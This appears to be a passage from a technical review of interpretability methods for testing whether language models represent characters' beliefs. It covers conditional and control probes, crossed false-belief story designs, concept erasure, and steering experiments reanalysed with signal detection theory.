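Perf is the performance of a probe trained on the input in brackets. The comparison can mislead when the activations and the baseline contain different information. Activations that encoded only the parts of speech of ambiguous words would score worse than word identity, because most words aren't ambiguous, but they would still contain something valuable. Conditional probing gives B to both probes:

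conditional performance = Perf(B and activations) − Perf(B and zeros)

The probe now needs the activations only for information that is missing from B. Using this method, Hewitt and colleagues found that information about parts of speech persists into much deeper layers of RoBERTa than the usual comparison suggests. The information that fades in later layers is what the word itself already provides.

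For a belief probe, the baseline B should contain the confounds a and s and their product a·s. A linear probe can't multiply a and s, so without the product in B, any activation feature that combines them this way, including the by-products discussed earlier, would count as information beyond the baseline. With the product included, the baseline predicts every protagonist label in the standard data, so the activations can't improve on it.

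The method becomes useful once the data include stories in which the access rule fails, such as the one where the coworker tells Noor about the swap. If a, s and as are the only inputs to the baseline, the share of such stories sets the limit on what the activations can add:

| Pairs on which the access rule is wrong | Accuracy from a, s and as | Most the activations can add |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard data) | 100% | 0 points |
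| 25% | 75% | 25 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50 points |

A probe that decodes Noor's belief in all these stories would add the full amount, while one that decodes only the access rule would add nothing. This comparison still wouldn't rule out a cue such as "tells her" unless the researcher balances that cue or adds it to B.

### Probes trained on the confound

Researchers can also train a rival probe on the confound itself. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) takes this approach, although it uses "belief states" in the Bayesian sense mentioned at the start. To test whether the model tracks only its predictions for the next token, the researchers checked whether probes for belief states outperformed controls for this alternative. In one of the random processes they tested, belief states and next-token predictions are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can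 distinguish them, and the researchers correctly found no advantage. In the standard BigToM data, belief is similarly hard to distinguish from the combination of a and s.

To check for the perceptual access confound, a researcher could train a probe on BigToM's control stories to detect whether Noor notices the musician, which has no bearing on her belief about the milk. They could then test the probe on the stories about the swap. If it separates true-belief from false-belief stories as well as a probe trained on the swap stories does, then detecting that someone noticed something is enough for the task.

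### Untrained models

Some of a probe's accuracy may come from the model's architecture rather than from anything the model has learned. To measure this, researchers train the same probe on a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang used a version of ELMo with trained word embeddings but untrained layers above them. A linear probe on this version labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer.

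Voita and Titov found larger differences on tasks that depend more on context:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code length, trained | Code length, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 kbits | 294 kbits |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 kbits | 1,081 kbits |
| Semantic role | 91.9% | 84.4% | 212 kbits | 365 kbits |

Bortoletto and colleagues' controls didn't include an untrained model, which would be an especially useful baseline for the protagonist label. Even with random weights, attention carries traces of "not" and of the statement to the last token, and a random feed-forward layer can combine them into features that a linear probe can read. If the protagonist probe did nearly as well on an untrained Llama-2, its success would be a by-product of the architecture. If it did clearly better on the trained model, that would show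 that training matters, but training could strengthen an access or tone feature as easily as a representation of belief.

### Controls in recent work

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used controlled linear probes to look for belief-like states in the residual stream and single attention heads of large models. They tested whether the probes tracked truth, whether steering along the probes' directions changed the models' behaviour, whether the probes' outputs were coherent, and whether one direction worked across subjects. The probes were strongly sensitive to truth but only moderately coherent, and training them on diverse data gave more consistent directions. Testing across datasets controls for features that predict truth in only one dataset, but not for features that predict it in all of them. The study also concerns what the model itself treats as true,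 so it has no counterpart to Noor, whose belief can differ from the facts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used controls to test a specific rival explanation. They re-examined experiments in which a model seemed to report its own internal states. In one, the original researchers chose a direction in the model's activations, sorted sentences into two classes by their position along it, and showed the model some examples. The model could then classify new sentences, which looked like self-knowledge.

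Singh and colleagues tested whether the text alone was enough to predict the labels. They trained linear classifiers on the average input embeddings of each sentence, before the model had processed them. For classes based on the main direction of variation in the activations, these classifiers generally matched or beat the model at predicting the class. In another experiment, the labels reflected how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned over a false answer in the prompt. Gemma 3-27B was right 48% of the time about the learned fact, while a classifier that saw only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer was right 57% of the time. For the false answer, neither beat the 57% accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

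These classifiers control for information that is easy to read from the words. They remove the reason for crediting the model with self-knowledge, although they can't show that it uses the same information.

One of the original directions came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations, so a model could classify the sentences by judging the behaviour they described. In their other control, Singh and colleagues permuted the ethical labels before training this probe, which gave them an arbitrary direction. When they sorted the sentences along it and repeated the test, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common class.

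This permutation is informative because the new classes still correspond to a direction in the model's activations. A model that could monitor that direction might succeed, while one that relied on ethics would fail. The result shows that the models' earlier success need not have depended on access to their activations. It doesn't prove that they lack such access, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples.

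A belief probe could face a similar test, with labels that are arbitrary but have the same logical structure as belief. Suppose each story about Noor also mentions whether her coworker likes the almond milk. Let b be 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't, and vary it independently of what Noor sees. The control label is true when b and s agree:

control label = 1 − b − s + 2bs

This is the formula for the protagonist label with b in place of a. The sentence "He does not like the almond milk" has the same negation and mentions the same milk as the sentence about Noor. But the label has no useful meaning, so a model has no obvious reason to compute it.

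If a linear probe decodes this label as well as it decodes the protagonist label, many such combinations can probably be decoded from the activations, and belief isn't needed to explain the protagonist result. If the probe does much worse on this label, the model processes the sentence about what Noor saw differently from one about what her coworker likes. The combined feature could still be the output of the access rule, which matches Noor's belief in all of these stories.

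## Datasets that separate belief from its correlates

Control labels can only expose a confound that is already in the data. Researchers can instead write stories in which Noor's belief does not correlate with what she saw, what the pitcher holds or which milk the text mentions last. Most such work tests models' answers rather than their activations, and it began because models kept using shortcuts to pass tests.

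### Early test sets and their regularities

Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, generated stories in the style of bAbi, a collection of toy reading tasks. Sally and Anne enter a kitchen where the milk is in the fridge, and Anne moves it to the pantry. The stories differ in what Sally does:

| Type of story | Sally | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
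|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | stays in the kitchen | pantry | pantry |
| False belief | leaves before the move | fridge | fridge |
| Second-order false belief | leaves before the move and returns once Anne has gone | pantry | fridge |

Other questions, about where the milk was at the beginning and where it really is now, check whether a model has followed the events. The dataset rules out the simplest shortcut based on reality, because a model that always names the pantry, where the milk really is, fails the false-belief stories.

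The stories in this dataset still contain words that signal a character's absence. Sally leaves in both kinds of false-belief story and never in a true-belief one, so a model can answer the question about Anne from the word "exited" alone, choosing the fridge if it appears and the pantry if it doesn't. To answer the question about Sally, a model must also register that she came back. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained several neural networks on the stories. Consistent with this difference, a memory network usually answered the question about Anne correctly but often failed the one about Sally, although people find the question about Anne harder. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the data so that Sally's answer was the same in both kinds of false-belief story, the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%, which suggests that it had learned an answer for each type of story.

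*Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) replaced these formulaic stories with ToMi, a dataset made by a less predictable generator. The generator shuffles who enters first and adds up to two movements by a third character and up to two irrelevant remarks, such as "Elizabeth loves the apple". It also discards surplus stories so that the three types are equally common.

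ToMi is most useful for probing in its simplest stories, where Anne moves an object and Sally leaves the room, in random order. Sally's belief about the object's location is false if she leaves before the move and true if she leaves after it. Apart from randomly added text, the two versions contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't distinguish them.

But ToMi characters only enter, leave and move things, and never tell each other anything, so what Sally could see still determines what she believes. The object moves only once, which leaves two candidate locations, and the access rule always gives the right one. The sentence about the move also names the new location last, so the last location mentioned is nearly always the real one.

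The mix of story types also rewards naming the object's real location, because Sally is right about the object in two of the three types. A model that always names the real location therefore answers two-thirds of the questions about her belief correctly. Tsvilodub and colleagues scored models only on ToMi's first-order false-belief questions, but a model could answer all of those correctly by always naming the original location.

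### Stress tests

Ullman's alterations had already shown that a model could keep attributing a false belief to a character who knew the truth, but he tested each alteration with only one story. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) evaluated models on six tasks, including a larger set of altered stories called Adv-CSFB. They report that the models had some theory-of-mind abilities, but that these were far from robust.

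In some altered stories of this kind, including two of Ullman's, someone trustworthy tells a character the truth. The character can then be right about something they haven't seen, so a model that judged beliefs only by what characters see would fail these stories.

Items in which the character's belief is true do not separate belief from reality, because a model could pass them by always naming the real state of the world. Only false-belief items can detect this shortcut.

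### A crossed version of Noor's story

A crossed design varies the correlates independently. The table below compares Noor's belief with the answers of four simple readers, each of which uses one rule:

- "Access only" answers almond if Noor saw what her coworker did and oat if she didn't, which works in the standard stories.
- "Access rule" names the real milk if she saw what he did and the other milk if she didn't.
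- "Reality only" names the milk that is really in the pitcher.
- "Last mention" names whichever milk the text mentions last.

| Version of the story | Noor believes | Access only | Access rule | Reality only | Last mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the swap | almond | almond | almond | almond | almond |
| She did not see it | oat | oat | oat | almond | almond |
| She did not see it, but the coworker told her | almond | oat | oat | almond | almond |
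| She saw it, but he later told her, falsely, that he had put back the oat milk | oat | almond | almond | almond | oat |
| No swap: she watched him fill a second pitcher with almond milk | oat | almond | oat | oat | almond |
| He swapped the milk and swapped it back, and she saw neither | oat | oat | almond | oat | oat |
| She saw the swap, but the text mentions oat milk last | almond | almond | almond | almond | oat |

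No single row can separate all the readers, because two milks allow only two answers. The standard pair of stories, in which she either sees the swap or misses it, distinguishes belief from the reality and last-mention readers, but both access readers still give the same answers as belief. The story in which the coworker tells her about the swap distinguishes belief from both access readers. The story without a swap separates the two access readers from each other, and the reality reader from the last-mention reader. The last two stories and the one in which she misses the swap make three rows, the smallest number that gives belief and the four readers five different patterns of answers.

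The other rows are worth including because a probe may combine cues. Suppose a probe outputs the last-mentioned milk whenever Noor sees or hears something, and the first-mentioned milk otherwise. It is right in five of the seven rows, failing only on the story without a swap and the one that mentions oat milk last. A probe that tracks only reality is also right in five rows, or 71%. Average accuracy over the whole table would therefore reveal little about which cues a probe uses, so results have to be reported row by row.

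A full design would present each of the first six versions in both orders of mention and with both statements, giving 24 pairs per template instead of the usual four. Another control would keep the coworker's words and change who hears them. He could tell Noor that the pitcher contains almond milk, or tell a customer while Noor is out of earshot. A probe that relied on the last thing anyone said would give the same output for both stories.

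### Training on one source of information and testing on another

A probe trained on every row could still learn a separate cue for each row, such as "sees", "tells" or "puts back". The stronger test is to train a probe on one way of gaining or lacking information and test it on another without retraining.

For example, a researcher could train the probe on stories in which Noor either sees or misses the swap, then test it on stories in which she always misses it but her coworker tells her about it in half of them. A probe that combines whether she saw the swap with the statement would accept "oat milk" in every test story, so it would score 100% when nobody tells her and 0% when her coworker does. A probe for the content of her belief should do well in both cases. A probe that detects whether Noor was informed, by any route, would also pass this test, but it would fail on stories in which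 the coworker lies to her.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may not understand the new stories, or it may store what Noor heard along a different direction from what she saw. Training a second probe on the testimony stories would help. If that probe also fails, the belief may not be linearly decodable in those stories, and the failed transfer gives no evidence about what the first probe detected. New wording can also shift all of a probe's scores up or down, so the researcher should check whether the probe ranks the correct statement above the incorrect one in each story, as well as whether its scores fall on the right side of 0.5.

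### The correlation between BigToM and ToMi

The usual evidence that belief probes generalise comes from Zhu and colleagues, who repeated their experiment on ToMi. They followed each story with a statement such as "Look for the belt in the bathtub" and trained new probes. As on BigToM, most heads predicted the oracle label, and a few in the middle layers also predicted the protagonist label. Across Mistral's attention heads, four-way probe accuracies on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.86.

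This shows that the same heads are useful on both datasets, but it isn't transfer in the sense above, because the researchers trained the probes separately on each. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between informative and uninformative heads. Suppose half of the heads score around 30% on both datasets and half around 65%. Within each half, let the scores vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, with no relation between the datasets. The variance between the halves is 17.5² ≈ 306 and the variance within them is 7² = 49, so

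correlation = 306 / (306 + 49) = 0.86

An attention head could rank in the better half just by carrying information from the story to the last token. As shown earlier, four-way probes also need only the variables *a* and *s*, which both datasets contain.

The probe directions are more relevant, because a single belief direction should work for both datasets. Zhu and colleagues found that the directions were moderately similar, but less similar than those for different tasks within BigToM. Some of the difference may be noise from small training sets.

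A probe that transfers from BigToM to ToMi could still be detecting perceptual access rather than belief, since characters in both datasets acquire false beliefs by missing an event. Successful transfer would do more to rule out reliance on wording. BigToM marks the missed event with phrases such as "does not see", while ToMi characters just leave the room, so a probe that relied on "not" should fail on ToMi.

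Zhu and colleagues added the four-way direction from BigToM to Mistral's activations while the model answered ToMi questions. Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while a random direction left it at 63.3%. Overall accuracy rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. If false-belief questions made up more than about a quarter of the set, accuracy on the rest must have fallen. A general push away from the object's real location would also raise accuracy on false-belief questions and lower it on the others.

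### A probing study with video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, the 2025 study of models that process video, could in principle separate access from the words that describe it. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of videos and texts set in a grid of coloured rooms. A white agent enters the red room. A yellow agent then enters the green room and either closes the door or leaves it open, and the white agent moves to the purple room. If the door is closed, the yellow agent should still believe that the white agent is in the red room.

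The door shows perceptual access visually, but the captions also state it. After the yellow agent closes the door, the caption adds that the agent "cannot see anything happening outside the green room". The main probing experiments gave the models video and captions together, so a probe could have relied on the word "cannot" without using the video.

The labels add another confound. For true-belief stories, the researchers contrasted correct and incorrect statements about the yellow agent's belief. For false-belief stories, the positive examples used a video limited to what the yellow agent could perceive, and the negative examples used the full video. A probe could separate the false-belief examples by detecting which video the model received.

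It is also doubtful that the main model understood the scenes. LLaVA-Next-Video correctly answered only 37.4% of basic questions, such as which room an agent had entered. On questions about the yellow agent's belief, it scored 53.2% for true beliefs and 42.8% for false ones, but it got both versions of a story right only 0.8% of the time. It was therefore right about exactly one version in 94.4% of pairs (53.2 + 42.8 − 2 × 0.8), presumably because it named the same room whether the door was open or closed. Its activations could still contain information it didn't use in its answers, but the captions and the limited videos are simpler explanations for the probes' success.

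A fairer test would train probes only on captions and test them only on videos. The researchers also probed a second dataset, MMToM-QA, which shows people looking for objects at home, but they again treated it as a separate experiment.

False-belief accuracy alone would also be misleading in GridToM's text-only results. When asked where the yellow agent believes the white agent is, Llama-3.3-70B answered every false-belief question correctly and every true-belief question incorrectly, even though the true-belief captions state that the yellow agent can see everything outside.

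### Datasets that include testimony and inference

No probing study appears to have used a dataset that varies perceptual access independently of testimony or inference. CausalToM varies who can see whom, but its characters don't tell each other anything. Steele and colleagues came closest to testing transfer. They found that subspaces for asserted beliefs also controlled derived beliefs, and vice versa. But they used interventions instead of probes, and every derived belief in their stories depends on sight.

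OmniToM has the most suitable labels. Bawatneh and colleagues annotated 22,343 beliefs in 895 stories and recorded whether each one came from perception, memory, testimony, inference or another source. A researcher could train a probe on beliefs from perception and test it on beliefs from testimony. But the short stories are not matched to differ only in the source of a belief, so topic and wording would vary too. The "knowledge access" label records whether a belief is private, shared or public, not whether a character witnessed an event. Bawatneh and colleagues tested only the models' written output.

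*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how an observer infers what others believe, includes a variation on the story of Sam and the mislabelled bag. Someone Sam trusts tells her that the bag contains popcorn before she reads the label "chocolate". She should still believe that person, so a probe that followed the most recent evidence would give the wrong answer.

### Costs of separating the variables

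Stories that break the usual correlations are often odd. Few people would write about a coworker who swaps the milk, swaps it back and goes unnoticed both times. In some GridToM captions, the white agent sees that the green door is closed just as the yellow agent opens it, a detail included only to give the white agent a false belief about what the yellow agent believes. Some ordinary situations are also rare in training text because people don't mention everything that is true, which is known as reporting bias. A probe may therefore fail on such a story because the story is unusual, not because the model lacks a representation of belief.

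Strictly controlled datasets usually have few templates. Rivière and colleagues used 192 versions of the wine stories, but these cover only 12 scenarios, and Steele and colleagues acknowledge their small set of templates as a limitation. If a probe's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 11 points with 12 templates and 3 points with 200. Adding versions of each template doesn't reduce this margin.

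A model may also fail a belief task because it misunderstood the story itself. Keller and Eisenmann attribute many errors on altered tasks to this. The remedy is to ask about each step separately. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), models answer questions about the world, what a character had access to, what the character believes and what to do next, each in a fresh prompt. Some prompts supply the correct access information to test whether the model can infer the belief from it. A probing study could keep only the stories for which the model answers the world and access questions correctly. Selecting by the belief question instead would remove cases in which the model represents a belief but doesn't use it.

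Labels are the hardest part, since people may disagree about what a character believes. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMi stories that didn't say which room a container was in, so common sense could change the answer. The solution was to add a sentence such as "The bathtub is in the cellar", which also appears in Zhu and colleagues' example. *TimeToM* (2024) likewise used an updated version of ToMi. In GridToM, people who saw only the video agreed with the true-belief label for the yellow agent 84.6% of the time, although the researchers had explained the rules. Some doubted that an agent could see everything outside through one open door.

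Sometimes the character has no belief to label. *The Theory of Mind Utility* includes a version in which Sam has never come across the bag, so she has no belief about its contents. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), a driver named Jake who can't read reaches a road sign, and the model must say which way he will turn, although the story gives no basis for an answer.

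Testimony is difficult to use because Noor might not believe her coworker. The same 2026 paper avoids this problem in a story about a mislabelled shoe box by stating that "Jake believed his friend". This makes the correct label clear, but it also comes close to stating Jake's belief outright, so the model no longer has to infer whether he accepts what he hears. A story can instead give Noor good reason to trust her coworker, and the researcher can ask people what she believes.

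Collecting such judgments takes time. For OmniToM, annotating 21 stories by hand and working on the annotation scheme took more than 1,000 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the other 895 stories. A probe trained on those labels would partly learn Claude's judgments about belief, including its mistakes. For a small crossed dataset, people could check every version of every template, and the researcher could exclude any they disagree on.

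## What interventions on activations add

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Better stories can't test this, because they only change what the probe has to distinguish. Researchers can erase a variable or push the activations along a direction the probe has found, though either change may affect several variables at once.

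### Erasing a variable

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in its last layer. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT could still predict the right word, compared with 94% of the time before the removal.

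| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could detect the start of a phrase well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a result like this applies only to the layer tested.

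The last column is an essential control. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions would ruin almost any task, so the result for grammatical relations reveals little. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This restored word prediction to 97% for parts of speech but only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other information.

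*LEACE* (2023) describes a more economical method. If two groups of examples have the same average activations, no linear classifier trained to minimise an ordinary loss can do better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the two groups differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a variable with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If the researcher knows the variable's value z for every example, there is a simpler version:

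x′ = x − (μ₁ − μ₀)(z − z̄)

μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' average activations, and z̄ is the average of z. When Noor sees the swap in half of the stories, erasing access moves each story's activations halfway towards the other group's average.

Erasure is closely related to steering, discussed below. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a steering direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

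### Erasing access from a belief probe

Erasure suggests an obvious experiment: remove perceptual access from the activations and test whether a new probe can still decode belief. In the standard stories, however, the result is largely predictable. Access alone does not predict the protagonist label, so a feature that combines access (a) with statement type (s) to match this label has the same average in both groups, and the simpler version of LEACE leaves it alone. With ideal activations, linear probes would score as follows:

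| What the activations encode | Protagonist label, before and after erasing a | Four-way label, before and after erasing a |
|---|---|---|
| a and s separately | 50%, 50% | 100%, 50% |
| a, s and a feature that combines them | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The experiment would still be worth running on Zhu and colleagues' four-way probe. If its accuracy fell from 79% to about 50%, the probe had probably been using access and statement type separately. But a protagonist probe that stayed accurate after erasure could be using Noor's belief, the access rule or the tone of the sentences, since all three are combined features.

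A stricter form of erasure has the opposite problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes removing a variable across the whole dataset from removing it separately within each class of the task. Erasing access separately for each type of statement would also erase belief, because the protagonist label is the same as access for statements about almond milk and the reverse of access for statements about oat milk.

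The crossed stories described above avoid this problem. If the access rule is wrong in half of them, belief and access are unrelated within each type of statement, and erasing one need not damage the other. If some correlation remains, the researcher could use a related method, SPLINCE. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), SPLINCE also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label.

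The researcher should then run the model on the edited activations. Erasing perceptual access should make the model's answers the same whether Noor saw or missed the swap, but it should not affect its answers when her coworker tells her about the swap. Erasing the actual contents of the pitcher should not make answers about her belief worse, and might improve them if the model has a reality bias.

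The erasure is effective only if it covers every token and layer where the variable appears. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found can retrieve information from earlier tokens, so a model could recover information about perceptual access if a researcher erased it only at the last token. The model's feed-forward networks could also recover information that no linear probe can detect.

No study appears to have erased access or world state in this way to test a belief probe. In the closest experiment, Steele and colleagues removed the router that selects between belief and reality, but they didn't test how the models work out what a character believes.

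### Steering along a probe's direction

Zhu and colleagues added to the activations instead of removing anything. They used inference-time intervention, which selects the attention heads with the most accurate probes (16 in their experiments) and changes the output of each head while the model generates its answer:

new output = old output + ασθ

θ is a direction, usually taken from the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. The table shows the effect on Forward Belief questions, with 100 stories per condition.

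| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both correct | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Statement true for the protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Statement false in fact | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| True for the protagonist, false in fact | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

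The direction in the last row comes from the four-way probe. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it plays a pivotal role in reasoning about beliefs. But in their data, whenever a statement is "true for the protagonist, false in fact", the protagonist did not see the change and the statement names the original state. Pushing activations towards either of these features would make the model name the original state more often, even if it had no representation of belief.

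The protagonist direction had almost no effect, although it comes from the only probe whose accuracy is hard to explain by a and s alone. As suggested earlier for Mistral's wrong answers, a stronger oracle signal may outweigh the feature, or the model may not use the feature. The choice of heads may also matter, since the two kinds of probe are most accurate in different layers.

### Sensitivity and bias

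Steering with the four-way direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions but reduced it on true-belief questions. The model may have become better at distinguishing characters who saw the change from those who didn't, or it may just have become more likely to name the original state for both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, can separate these two explanations.

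Let H be the share of true-belief questions on which the model names the changed state, and F the share of false-belief questions on which it does so. H is then the true-belief accuracy, and F is 1 minus the false-belief accuracy. Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the answers don't depend on what the character saw. A negative c means that the model leans towards the changed state. For Mistral before steering, H is 0.95 and F is 0.67:

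d′ = 1.64 − 0.44 = 1.20

c = −½(1.64 + 0.44) = −1.04

Zhu and colleagues did not do this calculation, but their published accuracies are enough for it:

| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unsteered | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.20 | −1.04 |
| Mistral, steered | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.45 | −0.31 |
| DeepSeek, unsteered | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek, steered | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

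Most of the change in Mistral is a change in bias. If d′ had stayed at 1.20 and only c had moved, the model would have scored 82% on true beliefs and 61% on false ones. The shift in c alone accounts for about 28 of the 33 points gained on false beliefs. Mistral could already distinguish the two kinds of story to some extent, but its strong bias toward the changed state hid this.

DeepSeek's sensitivity rose more, from 0.54 to 0.98, but neither increase is well established. Treating the steered and unsteered runs as independent samples gives a margin of error on the change in d′ of about 0.6 for Mistral and 0.5 for DeepSeek. The true margins are probably smaller because both runs used the same stories.

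Zhu and colleagues also applied the Forward Belief direction to Mistral's Backward Belief questions, where the model must infer a belief from an action. Accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on false beliefs but fell from 91% to 73% on true beliefs. Sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.31, so mainly the bias transferred. Zhu and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the direction represents belief more generally.

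### What the changed answers look like

Zhu and colleagues print every Forward Belief answer that steering changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and these answers complicate the calculation. The questions have two options, a and b, and answers in the wrong format count as errors. Three of the ten true-belief answers that Mistral got wrong only with steering still gave the right letter but then continued into other text. In 13 of the 33 false-belief answers that it got right only with steering, the unsteered model had already named the right belief but given the wrong letter. For example, it answered "b" to the question about Juan's tomatoes but wrote that he believed they were ripe, which was option a.

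Counting these 16 answers as correct would make Mistral's sensitivity about 1.54 before steering and 1.59 after. This removes almost all of the apparent gain, though the correction is partial because the printed list leaves out answers that were wrong both times.

The steered answers also suggest that the direction pushes the model more towards the start of the story than towards the character's point of view. About a third of the false-belief answers that steering corrects in Mistral add a remark about time, such as "before the power outage", and none of the corresponding unsteered answers do. Some of the errors that steering introduces include the same kind of remark. In one, Hiro watches the wind snap the branches off his bonsai tree, but the steered model answers that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, "(initially)".

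DeepSeek's answers shifted towards one letter as well as one state:

| DeepSeek's changed answers | From b to a | From a to b |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the original state | 45 | 3 |
| Towards the changed state | 11 | 0 |

All 59 changes were towards option a, towards the original state, or both. The shift towards a matters because, in every story that Zhu and colleagues print in both versions, the correct option keeps the same letter. A model that ignored the story and always answered "a" would get both versions right or both wrong. So the "both correct" score, which normally protects against a bias towards one state, does not protect against a bias towards one letter.

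Bortoletto and colleagues used the same data split and report results that fit this pattern. Without steering, Llama-2-7B and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, false beliefs and both together, in all three tasks. Inference-time intervention raised all these scores to 54% for Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B. If one letter is correct in about 44% of the stories, a model could improve by almost exactly this much without using the story, by switching from always answering with that letter to always answering with the other. The switch would also raise d′ from −0.30 to 0.20, a slightly larger gain than DeepSeek's.

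Randomising the letters separately for each version would fix this problem. A researcher could then steer the model on the crossed stories to find out what the direction represents. The table shows the answer that each kind of push would favour in a model that otherwise understands the stories.

| Story | "Original state" | "She did not see" | "Not the real state" | "Take Noor's perspective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
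| Noor sees the swap | oat | oat | oat | almond |
| She misses the swap, but her coworker tells her | oat | almond | oat | almond |
| No swap: she watches him fill a second pitcher with almond milk | oat | oat | almond | oat |

### Contrastive activation addition

Only a push towards Noor's perspective should improve answers about both true and false beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues achieved this with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which needs no probe. They gave the model each story with a correct and an incorrect completion, and averaged the difference between the activations:

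v = average of [activations(story, correct completion) − activations(story, incorrect completion)]

They then added a multiple of v to the residual stream at one layer, at every token after the prompt. They derived v from Forward Belief stories but also tested it on the other two tasks. The table gives Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy on true belief, on false belief, and how often it got both right.

| Task | Unsteered | Inference-time intervention | CAA |
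|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Belief | 84 / 56 / 47% | 84 / 65 / 59% | 97 / 94 / 91% |
| Forward Action | 78 / 51 / 38% | 78 / 58 / 47% | 80 / 71 / 54% |
| Backward Belief | 72 / 48 / 31% | 72 / 60 / 48% | 97 / 94 / 87% |

On Forward Belief, d′ rose from 1.1 to 3.4 while the bias stayed small, so the gain is in sensitivity. A preference for one letter could not explain the gain, because it would leave "both correct" below 60%.

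In Bortoletto and colleagues' table, the scores in a row do not always come from the same steered model, because the layer and strength listed for each score often differ. For inference-time intervention, the unchanged true-belief scores come from a strength of zero, which means no steering. The table therefore can't show whether the setting that helped with false beliefs hurt true ones, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The choice of settings also seems to favour the best result for each score, which would inflate the gains somewhat.

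This doesn't undermine the main CAA result. All three Forward Belief scores come from layer 12 at the same strength. On Backward Belief, the true-belief score comes from layer 10 and the other two from layer 12. But the model gets both versions right 87% of the time at layer 12, so it must get at least 87% of the true-belief questions right there, which puts d′ at 2.7 or more.

### Belief or correctness

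CAA has an important advantage over the four-way direction. In a story where Noor sees the swap, the correct completion names almond milk and the incorrect one names oat milk. In a story where she misses it, these are reversed. If the training set contains both versions equally often, the separate effects of naming the original or changed state cancel out. The effect of access cancels within each story because both completions follow the same text. This leaves whatever distinguishes correct completions from incorrect ones.

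Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. It could also be a general signal that an answer is correct or fits the text. Every correct completion in the training set matches the character's belief, so the training set can't distinguish these possibilities. The vector can't supply the answer itself, because they add the same vector for every story and the correct answer differs between stories. The model must already have the information it needs, and the vector seems to make the model use it more reliably.

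A useful comparison would be to ask steered models what the pitcher really contains. In stories where Noor misses the swap, a vector for correctness should make the model answer "almond milk" more often. A vector for Noor's perspective should not have this effect, and might make the model answer "oat milk". Researchers could also try the same vector on questions about outdated photographs, or on reading questions that involve no people.

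Bortoletto and colleagues tested CAA on BigToM's control stories, such as the one with the musician, and report that accuracy improved for all 12 models. But for every model, the accuracies in the table of these results, with and without steering, are identical to the true-belief scores on Forward Belief. Different stories would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the table may repeat the earlier results by mistake. If the improvement is real, it slightly favours the correctness explanation, because the event in these stories doesn't affect what the character believes.

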